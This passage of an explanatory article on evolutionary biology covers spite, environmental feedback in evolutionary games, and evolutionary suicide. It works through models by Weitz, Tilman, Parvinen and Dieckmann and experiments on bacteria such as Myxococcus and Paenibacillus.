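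*K* gives only the direction of selection. Every patch in the model keeps *N* adults however bad its condition, so the model cannot show a population shrinking or dying out. Mullon and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Because numbers are fixed, the model also leaves out the advantage that restraint gains when healthy patches support more animals. A changed environment may also alter how much a selfish animal gains, which can affect the spread of its trait even when *K* is zero.

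### Costly harm after death

When *K* is negative, as in the last row of the table, selection can favour an animal that gives up some of its own offspring to make conditions worse after its death. Mullon and colleagues call this posthumous spite. Posthumous altruism also reduces the actor's own survival or reproduction, but it helps others, all of which live after the actor.

Spite can evolve because places to live are limited. If a pollutant lands mainly where the actor has few descendants, strangers there send out fewer young to compete with the actor's descendants. The actor does not need to recognise anyone as a relative or a stranger, as long as the pollutant and the actor's genes usually end up in different areas.

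In the model, spite is more likely when young animals and pollutants both readily leave their patch but travel very different distances. It is also more likely when the pollutant decays quickly, because a long-lasting pollutant has time to drift back towards the actor's descendants. Altruism is more likely when the young and the pollutants move little or travel similar distances, and when the effect on the environment lasts.

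Mullon and colleagues confirmed the prediction in computer simulations of 169 patches with 50 animals each. In each generation, 30% of the young left their home patch and travelled about 1.5 patches on average, while the pollutant always left the patch where it was produced and travelled about 8 patches. The animals evolved to produce the pollutant even though it brought them no benefit. This result extends the theory of spite, because most earlier models required animals to tell kin from non-kin, or groups to be small.

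This doesn't make spite a strong force. Scaled relatedness cannot fall below −1/(*DN* − 1), which is −1/8,449 in these simulations. At that limit, selection would favour an animal giving up one unit of its own payoff, such as food or energy, only if others lost more than 8,449 units in total. Spite evolves here because the producer's own loss rises with the fourth power of the amount of pollutant, so producing a little barely reduces its payoff. The model also assumes that all patches are alike and movement is symmetrical, which isn't true of real landscapes.

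Lehmann proposes some candidates for posthumous spite in nature. Bacteria release toxins that suppress competing strains, and the toxins may outlast the cells that made them. Some plants release chemicals into the soil that stunt their neighbours, including plants of later generations. To confirm posthumous spite in either case, biologists would have to show that releasing the toxin leaves the individual worse off over its lifetime and that the later harm falls mostly on non-relatives. Otherwise, the producer may benefit from the toxin while alive.

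Most environmental damage needs no such explanation, because individuals gain from the behaviour that causes it. A negative *K* would add a little to that gain, while a positive *K* would work against it.

### An inherited burrow and a well-mixed gas

Long-lasting structures are common in nature. Lehmann mentions the burrows of black-tailed prairie dogs, which can extend for several kilometres and house successive generations, and beaver dams, which may be hundreds of years old when they are inherited. Suppose that four adults share a burrow, 20% of their young leave, and 90% of any damage lasts into the next generation. By Lehmann's formula, selection favours fouling the burrow only if the private gain is more than 89% of the harm done to the residents in the first generation. Selection for keeping such a burrow in good condition could therefore be strong.

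Genes can also be linked to places without direct inheritance of the place itself. Ålund, McFarlane and colleagues (2024), in *Inheritance of Material Wealth in a Natural Population*, studied collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Öland. The birds depend on caterpillars to feed their young, and genetic differences between birds accounted for about 40% of the variation in how many caterpillars their territories held. Yet there was little evidence that birds inherited differences in their ability to win good territories. Ålund and colleagues conclude that the pattern is largely due to flycatchers returning to breed near their birthplace, so relatives end up in similar surroundings.

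This is good evidence that relatives can share an environment across generations, even in a bird that migrates to Africa every winter. It doesn't show that selection makes flycatchers look after their territories, because much of the difference in caterpillars comes from differences in the trees rather than the birds' own behaviour. Another complication is that a gene can become common because its carriers happen to live in a good place, even if they did nothing to make it good.

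Red squirrels in North America store spruce cones in hoards that typically outlive them, and the benefit usually passes to an unrelated squirrel. Fisher, Haines and colleagues (2019), in *Indirect effects on fitness between individuals that have never met*, found that squirrels bred earlier and had higher lifetime fitness if the hoard's previous owner was male, because males build larger hoards. The University of Alberta describes hoards of up to 145,000 cones, and one that 13 squirrels used in turn over 31 years.

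The later owners benefit, but their gain does little to explain why squirrels hoard, because a squirrel that stored extra cones for its successor would mostly be feeding another family. Hoarding can evolve because it feeds the hoarder, and the benefit to later owners is then a side effect, like the better soil left by Williams's earthworms. However, Ålund and colleagues note that female red squirrels breed earlier when they take over a cone-rich territory directly from their mothers. When a daughter inherits the territory, selection could favour leaving it well stocked.

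A gas that winds mix through the whole atmosphere is even less like the inherited burrow than the squirrels' hoards are. The descendants of the animals that release it may live close together and keep the same territory for a thousand generations, but the air there is no worse than the air anywhere else. For selection on genes, the same would be true of human generations. Selection could still work against releasing the gas if doing so injured the animal directly or wasted its energy, but the later harm would not strengthen that selection, whether it came after one generation or fifty.

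## When a changing environment alters what pays

The earlier example of animals that damage their own food supply assumed that a selfish animal stayed 0.05 ahead of a restrained one whether food was plentiful or nearly gone. That may be wrong. When food is scarce, trying to take more may harm an animal more than the extra food helps it. If the advantage of selfishness shrinks and eventually reverses as the environment declines, selection will then favour restraint, even without kinship or competition between groups.

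Biologists call this environmental feedback: behaviour changes the environment, and the changed environment alters which behaviour pays.

### A cycle of depletion and recovery

The best-known model of such feedback comes from Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. A tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource by users who each gain from taking more. The model follows two quantities: *x*, the share of the population that is restrained, and *n*, the state of the environment, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (as rich as it can be). They change over time as follows:

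d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*D*

d*n*/d*t* = *εn*(1 − *n*)[*θx* − (1 − *x*)]

*D* is the fitness of restrained individuals minus that of selfish ones, so restraint spreads when *D* is positive. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) slows the change when either type is rare, because selection then has little variation to act on. In the second equation, restrained individuals improve the environment at a rate *θ* and selfish ones degrade it at a rate of 1, so the environment improves whenever *x* is greater than 1/(1 + *θ*). The factor *n*(1 − *n*) keeps *n* between 0 and 1. *ε* is how fast the environment changes relative to behaviour, so when *ε* is small the environment changes more slowly than behaviour does.

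The feedback enters through *D*, which depends on *n*. Individuals meet in pairs, and

*D* = (1 − *n*)[*ax* + *b*(1 − *x*)] − *n*[*cx* + *d*(1 − *x*)]

In a depleted environment, restraint has an advantage of *a* with a restrained partner and *b* with a selfish one. In a rich environment, selfishness has an advantage of *c* with a restrained partner and *d* with a selfish one.

In the simplest example that Weitz and colleagues give, *a* and *c* are 2, *b* and *d* are 1, and *θ* is 2. *D* then equals (1 − 2*n*)(1 + *x*), so restraint pays whenever *n* is below 1/2. The environment improves whenever more than a third of the population is restrained. Starting from a poor environment with few restrained individuals, the population goes through four phases:

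| Environment | Restrained share | Selection favours | The environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Below 1/3 | Restraint | Worsens |
| Poor | Above 1/3 | Restraint | Improves |
| Rich | Above 1/3 | Selfishness | Improves |
| Rich | Below 1/3 | Selfishness | Worsens |

The last phase leads back to the first, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the last phase, selection keeps favouring selfishness while the environment gets worse, because the shared loss of fitness still cancels out. Selection reverses only because selfish individuals lose their fitness advantage over restrained ones when *n* falls below 1/2.

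With other payoffs, the swings may grow or die out. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes the four advantages as incentives to lead or follow a change in behaviour. In a rich environment, *c* is the incentive to "lead a gold rush" by turning selfish while everyone else is restrained, and *d* is the incentive to follow one. In a poor environment, *b* is the incentive to lead an environmental movement, and *a* is the incentive to follow one. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the swings grow if *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*, that is, if the incentives to follow outweigh the incentives to lead. Each change of behaviour then speeds up as it spreads, and overshoots.

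If the incentives to lead are stronger, the population settles down. In one example from Weitz and colleagues, it settles with a third of its members restrained and the environment at about 40% of its range. When the swings grow, the population comes closer to complete selfishness and the environment to complete depletion, and they stay near those extremes longer each time. In the equations, restraint can recover from any share, however tiny. But in a real population of 1,000, a type whose share falls below one in a thousand has died out, and it can return only through mutation or immigration.

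### What recovery requires

Weitz and colleagues also worked out what happens if restrained individuals don't always do better than selfish ones in a depleted environment. They still assumed that selfish individuals always do better in a rich one. The environment can then recover only if *b* is positive, meaning that in an environment selfish individuals have already depleted, a restrained individual surrounded by them does better than they do.

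If selfishness still does better in the poor environment whatever the partner does, the environment collapses permanently. The same happens if restraint does better there only when the partner is also restrained (*a* positive, *b* negative). A mostly restrained population could restore a poor environment once, but selfishness would then spread in the rich environment and degrade it again. By then, restrained individuals would be too rare to benefit from one another, so the environment would not recover.

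A positive *b* isn't always enough for the environment to recover. If *b* is 0.2 and *a* is −0.6, selection in a depleted environment favours restraint only while it is rare, and the restrained share of the population settles at 25%. When *θ* is 2, recovery needs a share of more than a third, so the environment stays depleted even though selection maintains some restraint. If *θ* were 4, the threshold would be a fifth and the environment would recover.

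So the argument depends on whether restraint is an advantage in poor surroundings, and we can't determine that from the model. A hungry cow on a nearly bare pasture has, if anything, more to gain from the last tuft of grass than a well-fed cow has from one tuft among thousands. Weitz and colleagues suggest bacteria as a better case. A bacterium that makes a nutrient, or an enzyme that releases one, may have an advantage while the nutrient is scarce. Once the nutrient is plentiful, bacteria that use it without helping to supply it can take over.

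Tilman and colleagues describe something similar in plants. Legumes such as clover house bacteria that take nitrogen from the air, so they do well on poor soil. Some of the nitrogen leaks out, and grasses, which can use it without the burden of housing bacteria, then displace the legumes. Here the two "strategies" are different species, and the researchers base their argument on what is known about such plants, not on measured cycles. In both cases, individuals restore the environment because doing so benefits them, and the improvement for everyone else is a side effect.

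Scarcity can also make restraint pay by making food expensive to find. In the harvesting model of Tilman and colleagues, a harvester's profit is

*e*(*vs* − *w*)

where *e* is its effort, *s* the size of the stock, *v* the return per unit of effort and of stock, and *w* the cost of a unit of effort. When *s* falls below *w*/*v*, every unit of effort loses money, or energy in the case of an animal, and those who make less effort do better. If low effort alone would leave harvesting profitable and high effort alone would not, the population always ends up as a stable mixture of the two types, without cycles.

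This does limit over-use, even when the harvesters are unrelated. But the limit applies only once *vs* equals *w*, when nobody makes a profit. The stock left at that point depends on what harvesting costs the harvester, not on how much stock is needed for regrowth. If harvesters break even at 20% of the full stock and then become twice as good at finding what remains, they will break even at 10%. The model also assumes that the stock can grow back from any level, so it leaves out species that cannot recover once they have become rare.

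*A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback* (Ito and Yamamichi, 2024) drops the assumption that selfishness is always the better strategy in a rich environment. The outcome then often depends on where the population starts. In one example, restraint is the better strategy in a poor environment only if more than half of the population is already restrained, and in a rich one only while fewer than three-quarters are. Some starting points lead to collapse and others to lasting coexistence, so a negative *b* does not always lead to collapse.

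They compare this result with experiments by Sanchez and Gore on yeast. One strain releases an enzyme that breaks down sugar, and another uses the sugar without making the enzyme. Some cultures died out after the non-producers took over. In others the two strains coexisted, and their numbers spiralled towards a balance, as in the model. These experiments are better evidence than the models alone, though a yeast cell that makes the enzyme gets some of the sugar before other cells can, and a grazer that spares a pasture has no such advantage.

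### Slow environments and delayed effects

In the model of Weitz and colleagues the speed of the environment makes no difference to the final outcome. Ito and Yamamichi confirmed this with simulations of the original case. Tilman and colleagues found that it matters a great deal once the environment has a tendency of its own, such as a stock that regrows or a pollutant that breaks down. For a pollutant, the second equation can take the form

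d*n*/d*t* = *ε*(*x* − *n*)

where *n* = 1 now means the cleanest state. Any given mixture of behaviour leads to its own level of pollution, and *n* moves towards that level. In the earlier model the environment has no such level and keeps moving until it nears one extreme or the other, however fast it moves.

Cycles then require both strong incentives to follow and a slow environment. With the payoffs that Tilman and colleagues use in one simulation (*a* = 3, *b* = 1, *c* = 2, *d* = 1), cycles appear only if *ε* is below about 0.065. Above that, the environment responds before behaviour shifts too far, and the population settles with about 58% of individuals showing restraint.

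Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, model the extreme case, in which the environment responds instantly, so *n* always equals *x*. The payoffs that produce endless cycles in the simplest example of Weitz and colleagues then lead the population to settle at half restrained and half selfish. Similarly, Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, report that group cooperation in one of their models becomes stable only if the feedback is fast enough. In the model of separate local resources in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), oscillation gives way to a steady state when the resource responds quickly.

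A delayed effect differs slightly from a slow environment, and *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models the delay explicitly. Everybody in the model harvests equally, but cooperators also put something back, which affects the resource only after a delay. An institution fines some of those who put nothing back. If cooperators return a fixed amount, the delay has no effect on the outcome, because they give up the same amount whatever the state of the resource. If they return a fraction of their harvest, they give up less when the resource is poor, and the length of the delay can change the outcome. In one example, the population settles down with a delay of 50 time units but oscillates forever with a delay of 59. Yan and colleagues warn that large swings could be dangerous in a small system, where chance events can cause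 a collapse.

They also found that if the resource grows more slowly than cooperators alone consume it, everyone ends up cooperating but the resource still runs out, whether or not there is a delay. Selection can thus favour the more restrained of two types even when both take too much.

When behaviour changes only by genetic evolution, the response is also slow. If a few animals that grazed less gained a 5% advantage only once the pasture was already poor, they would need about 100 generations to become a majority. The herd would keep over-grazing for most of that time.

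### Neighbours who don't respond

Feedback that rescues one population may fail when others use the same resource. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, extended the model of Weitz and colleagues to one "responsible" population and several "greedy" ones. Members of the responsible population do better by showing restraint when the resource is poor, while members of the greedy populations never do. The resource collapses if the greedy populations together extract it faster than the responsible population could restore it if all its members showed restraint.

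Below that limit, the responsible population has to make up for the others. Suppose it restores the resource at a rate of 1 when all its members are restrained and depletes it at 0.4 when all are selfish. On its own, it holds the resource steady with 29% of its members restrained. If its neighbours extract another 0.6, it needs 71%. The resource will then collapse if restraint isn't advantageous enough to become that common, even if the population could have sustained the resource alone.

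Repeated encounters may favour restraint. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) model individuals who meet the same partner repeatedly. Each individual has one probability of cooperating after its partner has cooperated and another after its partner has been selfish, and both probabilities evolve. They derive the conditions under which such responses sustain a resource, and examine how far rewards and punishments can prevent a tragedy even if selfishness dominates in a rich environment. This works between partners who can respond to each other, but an animal in a herd of thousands has no particular partner to hold responsible for the state of the grass.

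### Fewer rivals, less to fight over

Damage can also make selfishness less beneficial by reducing the number of competitors. The biologist Daniel Rankin modelled this in *Resolving the tragedy of the commons* (2007). Fighting and other forms of conflict lower population density. Each individual then meets fewer rivals and gains less from being good at beating them, so conflict evolves to a lower level than it would if density stayed constant.

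Suppose that large horns reduce an animal's fitness by 0.1 but add 0.02 for every rival it meets. Horns then increase its fitness overall if it meets more than five rivals. If fights between horned animals kill enough of them to reduce encounters to five per animal, horns stop spreading.

This brake depends on what the animals compete for. If they fight over territory, deaths leave more of it for each survivor, but if they eat food faster than it regrows, the food may shrink along with the population. A thousand animals with 10,000 kilograms of grass have 10 kilograms each, and so do 500 animals with 5,000 kilograms. Competition is then as fierce as before even though the population has halved, and in some models of consumers and their food, it drives the population extinct.

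### Keeping up with change from outside

Selection can also adapt individuals to a worsening environment. Theorists usually treat the change as imposed from outside, as with a warming climate. In *Evolution and extinction in response to environmental change* (1993), Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled a trait whose best value changes steadily. Selection moves the population's average in the same direction, but the average always lags behind the best value.

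In a simple version of the model, the population's growth rate per generation is

*g* = *g*<sub>max</sub> − *L*²/(2*V*)

where *g*<sub>max</sub> is the growth rate when the average is at its best value, *L* is the lag, and *V* measures how wide a mismatch individuals can tolerate. Selection moves the average by *GL*/*V* per generation, where *G* is the amount of inherited variation in the trait (its genetic variance). A longer lag makes selection stronger, so the lag grows until the average moves as fast as the best value does. If that speed is *k*, the lag levels off at *kV*/*G*. Putting this into the first equation and setting growth to zero gives the critical rate of change:

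*k*<sub>c</sub> = *G*√(2*g*<sub>max</sub>/*V*)

Suppose the trait is the temperature at which an animal does best, with *G* = 0.5, *V* = 25 and *g*<sub>max</sub> = 0.1. The critical rate is then about 0.045 °C per generation.

| Warming per generation | Final lag | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.08 |
| 0.04 °C | 2.0 °C | 0.02 |
| 0.05 °C | 2.5 °C | −0.025 |

In the last row, the population keeps adapting at its maximum rate but still dies out. The limit is per generation, so an animal that breeds every year can keep up with a climate that warms by 0.02 °C a year. For an animal with a ten-year generation, the same climate warms by 0.2 °C per generation, more than four times the limit.

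In *Evolution and extinction in a changing environment* (1995), Reinhard Bürger and Lynch added chance events and finite population size, which lower the limit. A shrinking population loses genetic variation, so it lags further behind the changing environment and shrinks faster. Biologists often conclude from these two papers that few populations could keep up for long with a change of more than about a tenth of the trait's standard deviation per generation, and that many would fail at much lower rates.

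When a population adapts to a sudden change quickly enough to avoid extinction, biologists call it evolutionary rescue. If 1% of 10,000 animals can withstand the new conditions and increase by 10% each generation, while the rest decline by 20%, the population falls to about 730 after 17 generations and then recovers. A population of 100 would start with a single resistant animal, which could easily die in an accident. Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez saw that size mattered in this way in 2009, when they exposed yeast to salt concentrations that its ancestors could not survive. Most large populations declined and then recovered, while most small ones died out.

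Adapting to a changing environment can drive a population extinct. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory* (2013), Régis Ferrière and Stéphane Legendre call this "evolutionary trapping". Selection holds a population at the trait that no rival can beat under current conditions. As conditions change, that trait changes too, and the population follows it until it can no longer sustain itself, even though its trait still beats any rival. Ferrière and Legendre point out that low genetic variation, which normally makes evolutionary rescue less likely, may reduce this danger by slowing the population's evolution.

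### Tolerance is not restraint

When an environment worsens, selection favours tolerance of the new conditions rather than restraint in causing them. This is true whether the animals themselves or a volcano polluted the air.

Suppose that 10,000 animals release a pollutant that lowers the fitness of each of them by 0.3, and that releasing it raises an animal's own fitness by 0.05. A mutation that halves the harm to its carrier but otherwise lowers its fitness by 0.05 leaves the carrier 0.1 ahead of the others, so it spreads. A mutation that stops its carrier from polluting also lowers its fitness by 0.05. It removes only a ten-thousandth of the pollution, which raises every animal's fitness, including the carrier's, by 0.00003. The first mutation can take over the population while the air stays just as dirty.

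Tolerance of scarcity can delay the point at which restraint becomes advantageous. In the harvesting model, high effort stops being advantageous when the stock falls to *w*/*v*. An animal that has adapted to scarcity by using less energy to search has a lower *w*, so it can keep feeding at a net gain where its ancestors would have had to stop. If *w* falls by a quarter, the break-even stock drops from 20% to 15% of the full stock, so the adapted animals deplete the environment further.

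## How selection within a population can drive it extinct

In the previous section's harvesting model, a stock could grow back from any level, so overuse left the harvesters poor but alive. Many real stocks can't recover once they fall too low. A plant that becomes too sparse may attract no pollinators, and a fish that spawns in shoals may fail to breed once the shoals have gone. If selection keeps favouring individuals that take more of such a stock, the population can destroy it and then die out.

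Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when natural selection within a viable population drives that population to extinction. The population could have survived with its earlier trait, but it dies out because selection favoured a different one. In evolutionary trapping, by contrast, conditions are already changing for some other reason.

### A consumer that harvests too well

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, describe a simple case in which animals feed on a living resource. *N* is the density of the resource, *C* the density of the consumers, and *s* their harvesting intensity. The two populations change as follows:

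d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*aN*/(1 + *N*) − *d* − *hN*] − *sNC*

d*C*/d*t* = *esNC* − (*m* + *qC*)*C*

The expression in square brackets is the resource's birth rate per head minus its death rate, and *sNC* is what the consumers eat. In the second equation, *e* is how efficiently consumers turn food into young, *m* is their basic death rate, and *q* sets how much competition among them adds to their deaths. Parvinen and Dieckmann use *a* = 18, *d* = 1, *h* = 8, *e* = 0.9, *m* = 0.1 and *q* = 6.

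The resource's birth rate per head, *aN*/(1 + *N*), falls towards zero as the resource becomes rare. Biologists call this an Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. Individuals do better when others of their kind are nearby, for instance because they find mates more easily. With these numbers and no consumers, births equal deaths at densities of 1 and 0.125. Between these densities the resource grows back towards 1, but below 0.125 it dies out even if nothing eats it.

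Now suppose that a mutant consumer with intensity *s*′ appears in a population that has settled at intensity *s*. Its invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a rare new type in the environment set by the established type, is *es*′*N* − *m* − *qC*. The established type is neither growing nor shrinking, so *esN* − *m* − *qC* is zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves

*e*(*s*′ − *s*)*N*

This is positive whenever *s*′ is greater than *s*, so harder harvesting always spreads, however scarce the food.

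The next table follows from the equations. At each intensity, the resource can hold steady at two densities. The upper one is stable, so the resource returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower one is a tipping point, and a resource that falls well below it collapses.

| Harvesting intensity | Resource, stable level | Resource, tipping point | Consumers at the stable level |
|---|---|---|---|
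| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Above 4.28 | none | none | 0 |

Up to an intensity of about 3, harder harvesting also increases the number of consumers. Beyond that, their numbers fall, but selection still favours harder harvesting. At 4.28, the resource's stable level meets the tipping point, and above that intensity the resource cannot hold steady at any level.

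In a population that has reached an intensity of 4.2, with the resource at 0.36, a mutant with an intensity of 4.3 grows at 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.36, or about 3% per unit of time, so it spreads. As it takes over, average harvesting exceeds the limit, the resource collapses, and both populations vanish. The mutants keep their advantage over the older type throughout the collapse, as Dawkins's greediest lions did.

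According to Parvinen and Dieckmann, the simplest thing that could prevent this is a cost that falls on the harvester itself. Suppose that harvesting at intensity *s* also reduces a consumer's growth rate by 0.125*s*², because the hardest harvesters wear themselves out. Selection then stops at an intensity of about 3, with the resource at 0.83. Since no animal can eat without limit, costs of this kind must be common. But the cost depends on the consumer's body, while the intensity at which the resource collapses depends on the resource's biology, so selection won't necessarily stop before the collapse.

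### Why the end has to be sudden

Just before the collapse, the resource is still at 0.29 and the consumers at more than half their greatest density. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann proved in *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations* (2002) that evolutionary suicide in their model requires such a sudden drop.

Suppose instead that a population shrank smoothly to zero as its trait approached some limit. Near the limit, the established type would be so rare that a mutant would fare as it would in an empty habitat. A mutant beyond the limit couldn't sustain itself even there, so it would die out. A mutant on the safe side could grow and would replace the established type. Selection would therefore move the trait away from the limit.

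When the drop is sudden, the habitat is far from empty. The mutant with an intensity of 4.3 feeds on a resource that animals with lower intensities have kept at 0.36. It couldn't keep the resource at that level by itself, but while it is rare, the other animals do so.

If the resource can grow back from any level, the populations in the consumer model no longer drop suddenly. Once harvesting is very intense, each further doubling of its intensity roughly halves both populations, and neither ever reaches zero. But real populations consist of whole animals, and a population that has halved often enough will die out in the first bad winter. The mathematical result therefore rules out extinction by selection alone in such cases, but not a long decline that ends in extinction by chance.

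For evolutionary suicide to occur, a sudden drop in population size must be possible, and selection must push the population towards it. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out when this happens and showed that it can happen even in a population that isn't divided into patches.

The earlier work did concern patches, and the trait that evolves is an animal's tendency to leave its home patch. Gyllenberg and colleagues model a very large number of patches. Animals that leave one may die on the way to another. Occasionally a catastrophe kills everyone in a patch, and new arrivals can then resettle it. If the population in each patch is subject to an Allee effect, a trickle of arrivals is too small to re-establish a population there.

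When catastrophes are rare, an animal usually does best by staying where it is, since travelling is dangerous and other patches are no better. Selection therefore reduces dispersal until too few animals travel to refill the patches that catastrophes empty. Every patch eventually suffers a catastrophe, so the whole population dies out. Gyllenberg and colleagues call it remarkable that too few catastrophes can cause extinction. Each animal avoids a risk to itself by staying, and the resulting harm is spread over all the patches, even though no animal takes too much of anything.

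Pathogens are an exception to the rule that evolution drives a population extinct only through a sudden drop. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, studied diseases whose spread depends on the proportion of hosts infected and not on how crowded the hosts are. Sexually transmitted diseases are roughly like this, because animals seek out mates even when few are left. As the host population shrinks, each infected host still meets as many others as before, so the pathogen's surroundings do not come to resemble an empty habitat. The proof for other models therefore doesn't apply, and a pathogen can evolve in a way that smoothly reduces the host population to zero.

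This can happen in two ways. The pathogen may become more deadly if deadlier strains also spread faster. It may also become milder, which can drive the hosts extinct if infected hosts have few young. Hosts with a mild infection live longer, so a larger share of the population is infected at any time, and births may no longer make up for deaths.

### When the most efficient type wins

Natural selection can drive a population extinct even in models where it always maximises a single measure of fitness, whatever mixture of types is present. According to Parvinen and Dieckmann, biologists have long since abandoned Darwin's view that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". But for some time extinction still seemed impossible in models of this kind, because the published examples of evolutionary suicide had all come from other models.

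Setting *q* to zero turns the consumer model into one of these. Consumers then affect one another only through the food, and a consumer's growth rate is *esN* − *m*. The type that can live on the least food displaces all others, so selection maximises *s*. Each new winner can survive on less food than the type it replaced, which can make the population seem to be getting safer.

A consumer breaks even when the resource is at *m*/(*es*). At an intensity of 0.15 this is 0.74, and both populations settle there. Once the intensity passes about 0.222, the break-even level falls below 0.5 and the two populations begin to rise and fall. At 0.224 they die out, even though the break-even level is still about 0.5, four times the density below which the resource cannot recover (0.125). The consumers keep multiplying while the resource is above the break-even level, so when it falls below that level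 there are too many of them, and they eat it down past 0.125 before enough of them have starved.

In a second example, Parvinen and Dieckmann leave out the food and follow a single population whose density next year is

*sx*²e<sup>−*x*</sup>

where *x* is its density this year and *s* its growth rate. The *x*² produces an Allee effect, and the last factor reduces breeding when the animals are crowded. A type with a 10% higher growth rate leaves 10% more young than its rivals under all conditions, so selection keeps raising *s*.

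The population dies out when *s* exceeds about 19.63. At that value, a density of 2 rises to 10.6 the next year, and crowding then cuts it to 0.054, the lowest density from which the population can recover. If *s* is any higher, the density falls below that level.

These differences affect how easily an observer could foresee the collapse. With *q* at 6, the population falls steadily for some time beforehand, which is easy to notice. In the other two examples, the warning is a change in how strongly the population fluctuates, which is easier to attribute to the weather.

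### Prey that hide too much

Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published the earliest example of evolutionary suicide in 1994, in which prey evolve to eat less. Vitale and Kisdi explain and extend it in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*. Prey that spend more time feeding have more young, but they also expose themselves to predators. A predator doesn't hunt while it is eating, so each capture makes the other prey a little safer for a while.

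In the simplest version, an animal's risk from each predator is proportional to

*c*/(1 + *c̄n*)

where *c* is its own feeding effort, *c̄* the average effort and *n* the density of prey. Suppose that everyone feeds at an effort of 1 and the density is 2, so the risk is 1/3. One animal that halves its effort halves its risk to 1/6. If all the others do the same, predators catch less, more of them are hunting at any moment, and the risk goes up to 1/4. The prey are also eating less and breeding less. If their density drops to 1 as a result, the risk is 1/3 again, and every animal now has only half of the feeding time.

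A cautious prey animal lowers its own risk and raises everyone else's, so its caution is selfish in the biological sense, even though it leaves more food for the others. In some versions of the model, caution spreads until the prey can no longer replace their losses, and the population crashes.

This requires predators that have something else to eat. If they depend on this one prey, they starve as it becomes scarce, leaving fewer predators to hunt the survivors. Matsuda and Abrams found that evolutionary suicide was impossible in that case. Vitale and Kisdi added a second prey species to the model. In one result, the first species evolves in a way that lets the second move in, and the second then supports enough predators for the first to evolve to extinction.

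In many models of this kind, the population survives. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, Parvinen and Brännström (2016) let animals evolve rules for choosing where to settle, as mites do when they attach themselves to honeybees. Selection usually spread the animals more evenly and made their numbers more stable, because an animal that avoids a crowded site benefits directly. It drove the population extinct only occasionally. The models therefore show that evolutionary suicide is possible and under what conditions, but not how often real species meet those conditions.

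### Cheating bacteria

Some of the best experimental evidence comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound. A small minority become spores, which can survive starvation, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants form few spores in groups of their own, but when mixed with normal cells they form more than their share of the spores.

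In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed several of these cheaters with normal cells and took the mixtures through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth, counting both types after each stage. The results depended on the cheater. Some persisted at high frequency without doing much damage, while others persisted only after a severe population crash. In some mixtures the cheaters disappeared and the normal cells survived. The entire population died out in others.

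The last result matches the definition closely. Normal cells can go through starvation and regrowth indefinitely. The cheaters increased because they did better within the group, and their increase left the group unable to make enough spores. The researchers added the cheaters, but similar ones also arise by mutation in laboratory cultures. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024), cheaters of this kind have repeatedly spread quickly in experiments, and some of those experiments have ended in population crashes or extinction.

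A population can sometimes recover from a crash. In 2006, Fiegna, Velicer and two colleagues reported that a cheater unable to make spores on its own had regained the ability through a single mutation. The new type outcompeted both the cheater and the original cooperator. Whether such a mutation arises in time is largely luck, and one is less likely to arise in a small population.

Strains that are all good at making spores can also harm each other. For *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) collected nine such strains from widely separated places and starved them in all 36 possible pairs. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In more than half, each strain harmed the other and the pair made fewer spores in total, in some cases none that survived. This is weaker evidence for evolutionary suicide, because the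 strains had evolved apart and the experiment didn't follow any trait as it spread, but it shows how destructive competition within a species can be.

### Bacteria that poison themselves with acid

In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1% glucose. The cells turned the sugar into acids, which lowered the liquid's pH from neutral to about 4, too acidic for this species to survive. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells. When they added enough buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, the population survived.

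Every cell in the liquid shared the harm, which grew with the number of cells. With a moderate amount of buffer, cultures that began with many cells died, while those that began with few survived. Slowing growth could therefore save the population. Reducing the sugar worked, as did adding moderate doses of salt, alcohol or the antibiotic kanamycin, even though all three harm bacteria.

To find out how common this is, Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 kinds of soil bacteria and tested those that changed the acidity most, in either direction. Of the 21 with reported results, five died with little buffer and grew with more. That is about a quarter of the strongest cases but only 4% of all the bacteria screened. The cells also lived in a well-shaken liquid with plenty of sugar. But their densities were within the range found in soil, and soil resists acidity slightly less than the liquid did.

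The experiment does not demonstrate evolutionary suicide, because the cells died within a day from behaviour they already had, without a new type having to spread. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that this behaviour may have evolved because a cell that uses sugar quickly outcompetes one that uses it slowly, even though the population dies as a result. This could be tested by mixing the bacterium with a mutant that produces acid more slowly. If the mutant survives alone but its share of the mixture falls until both die, that would support the explanation.

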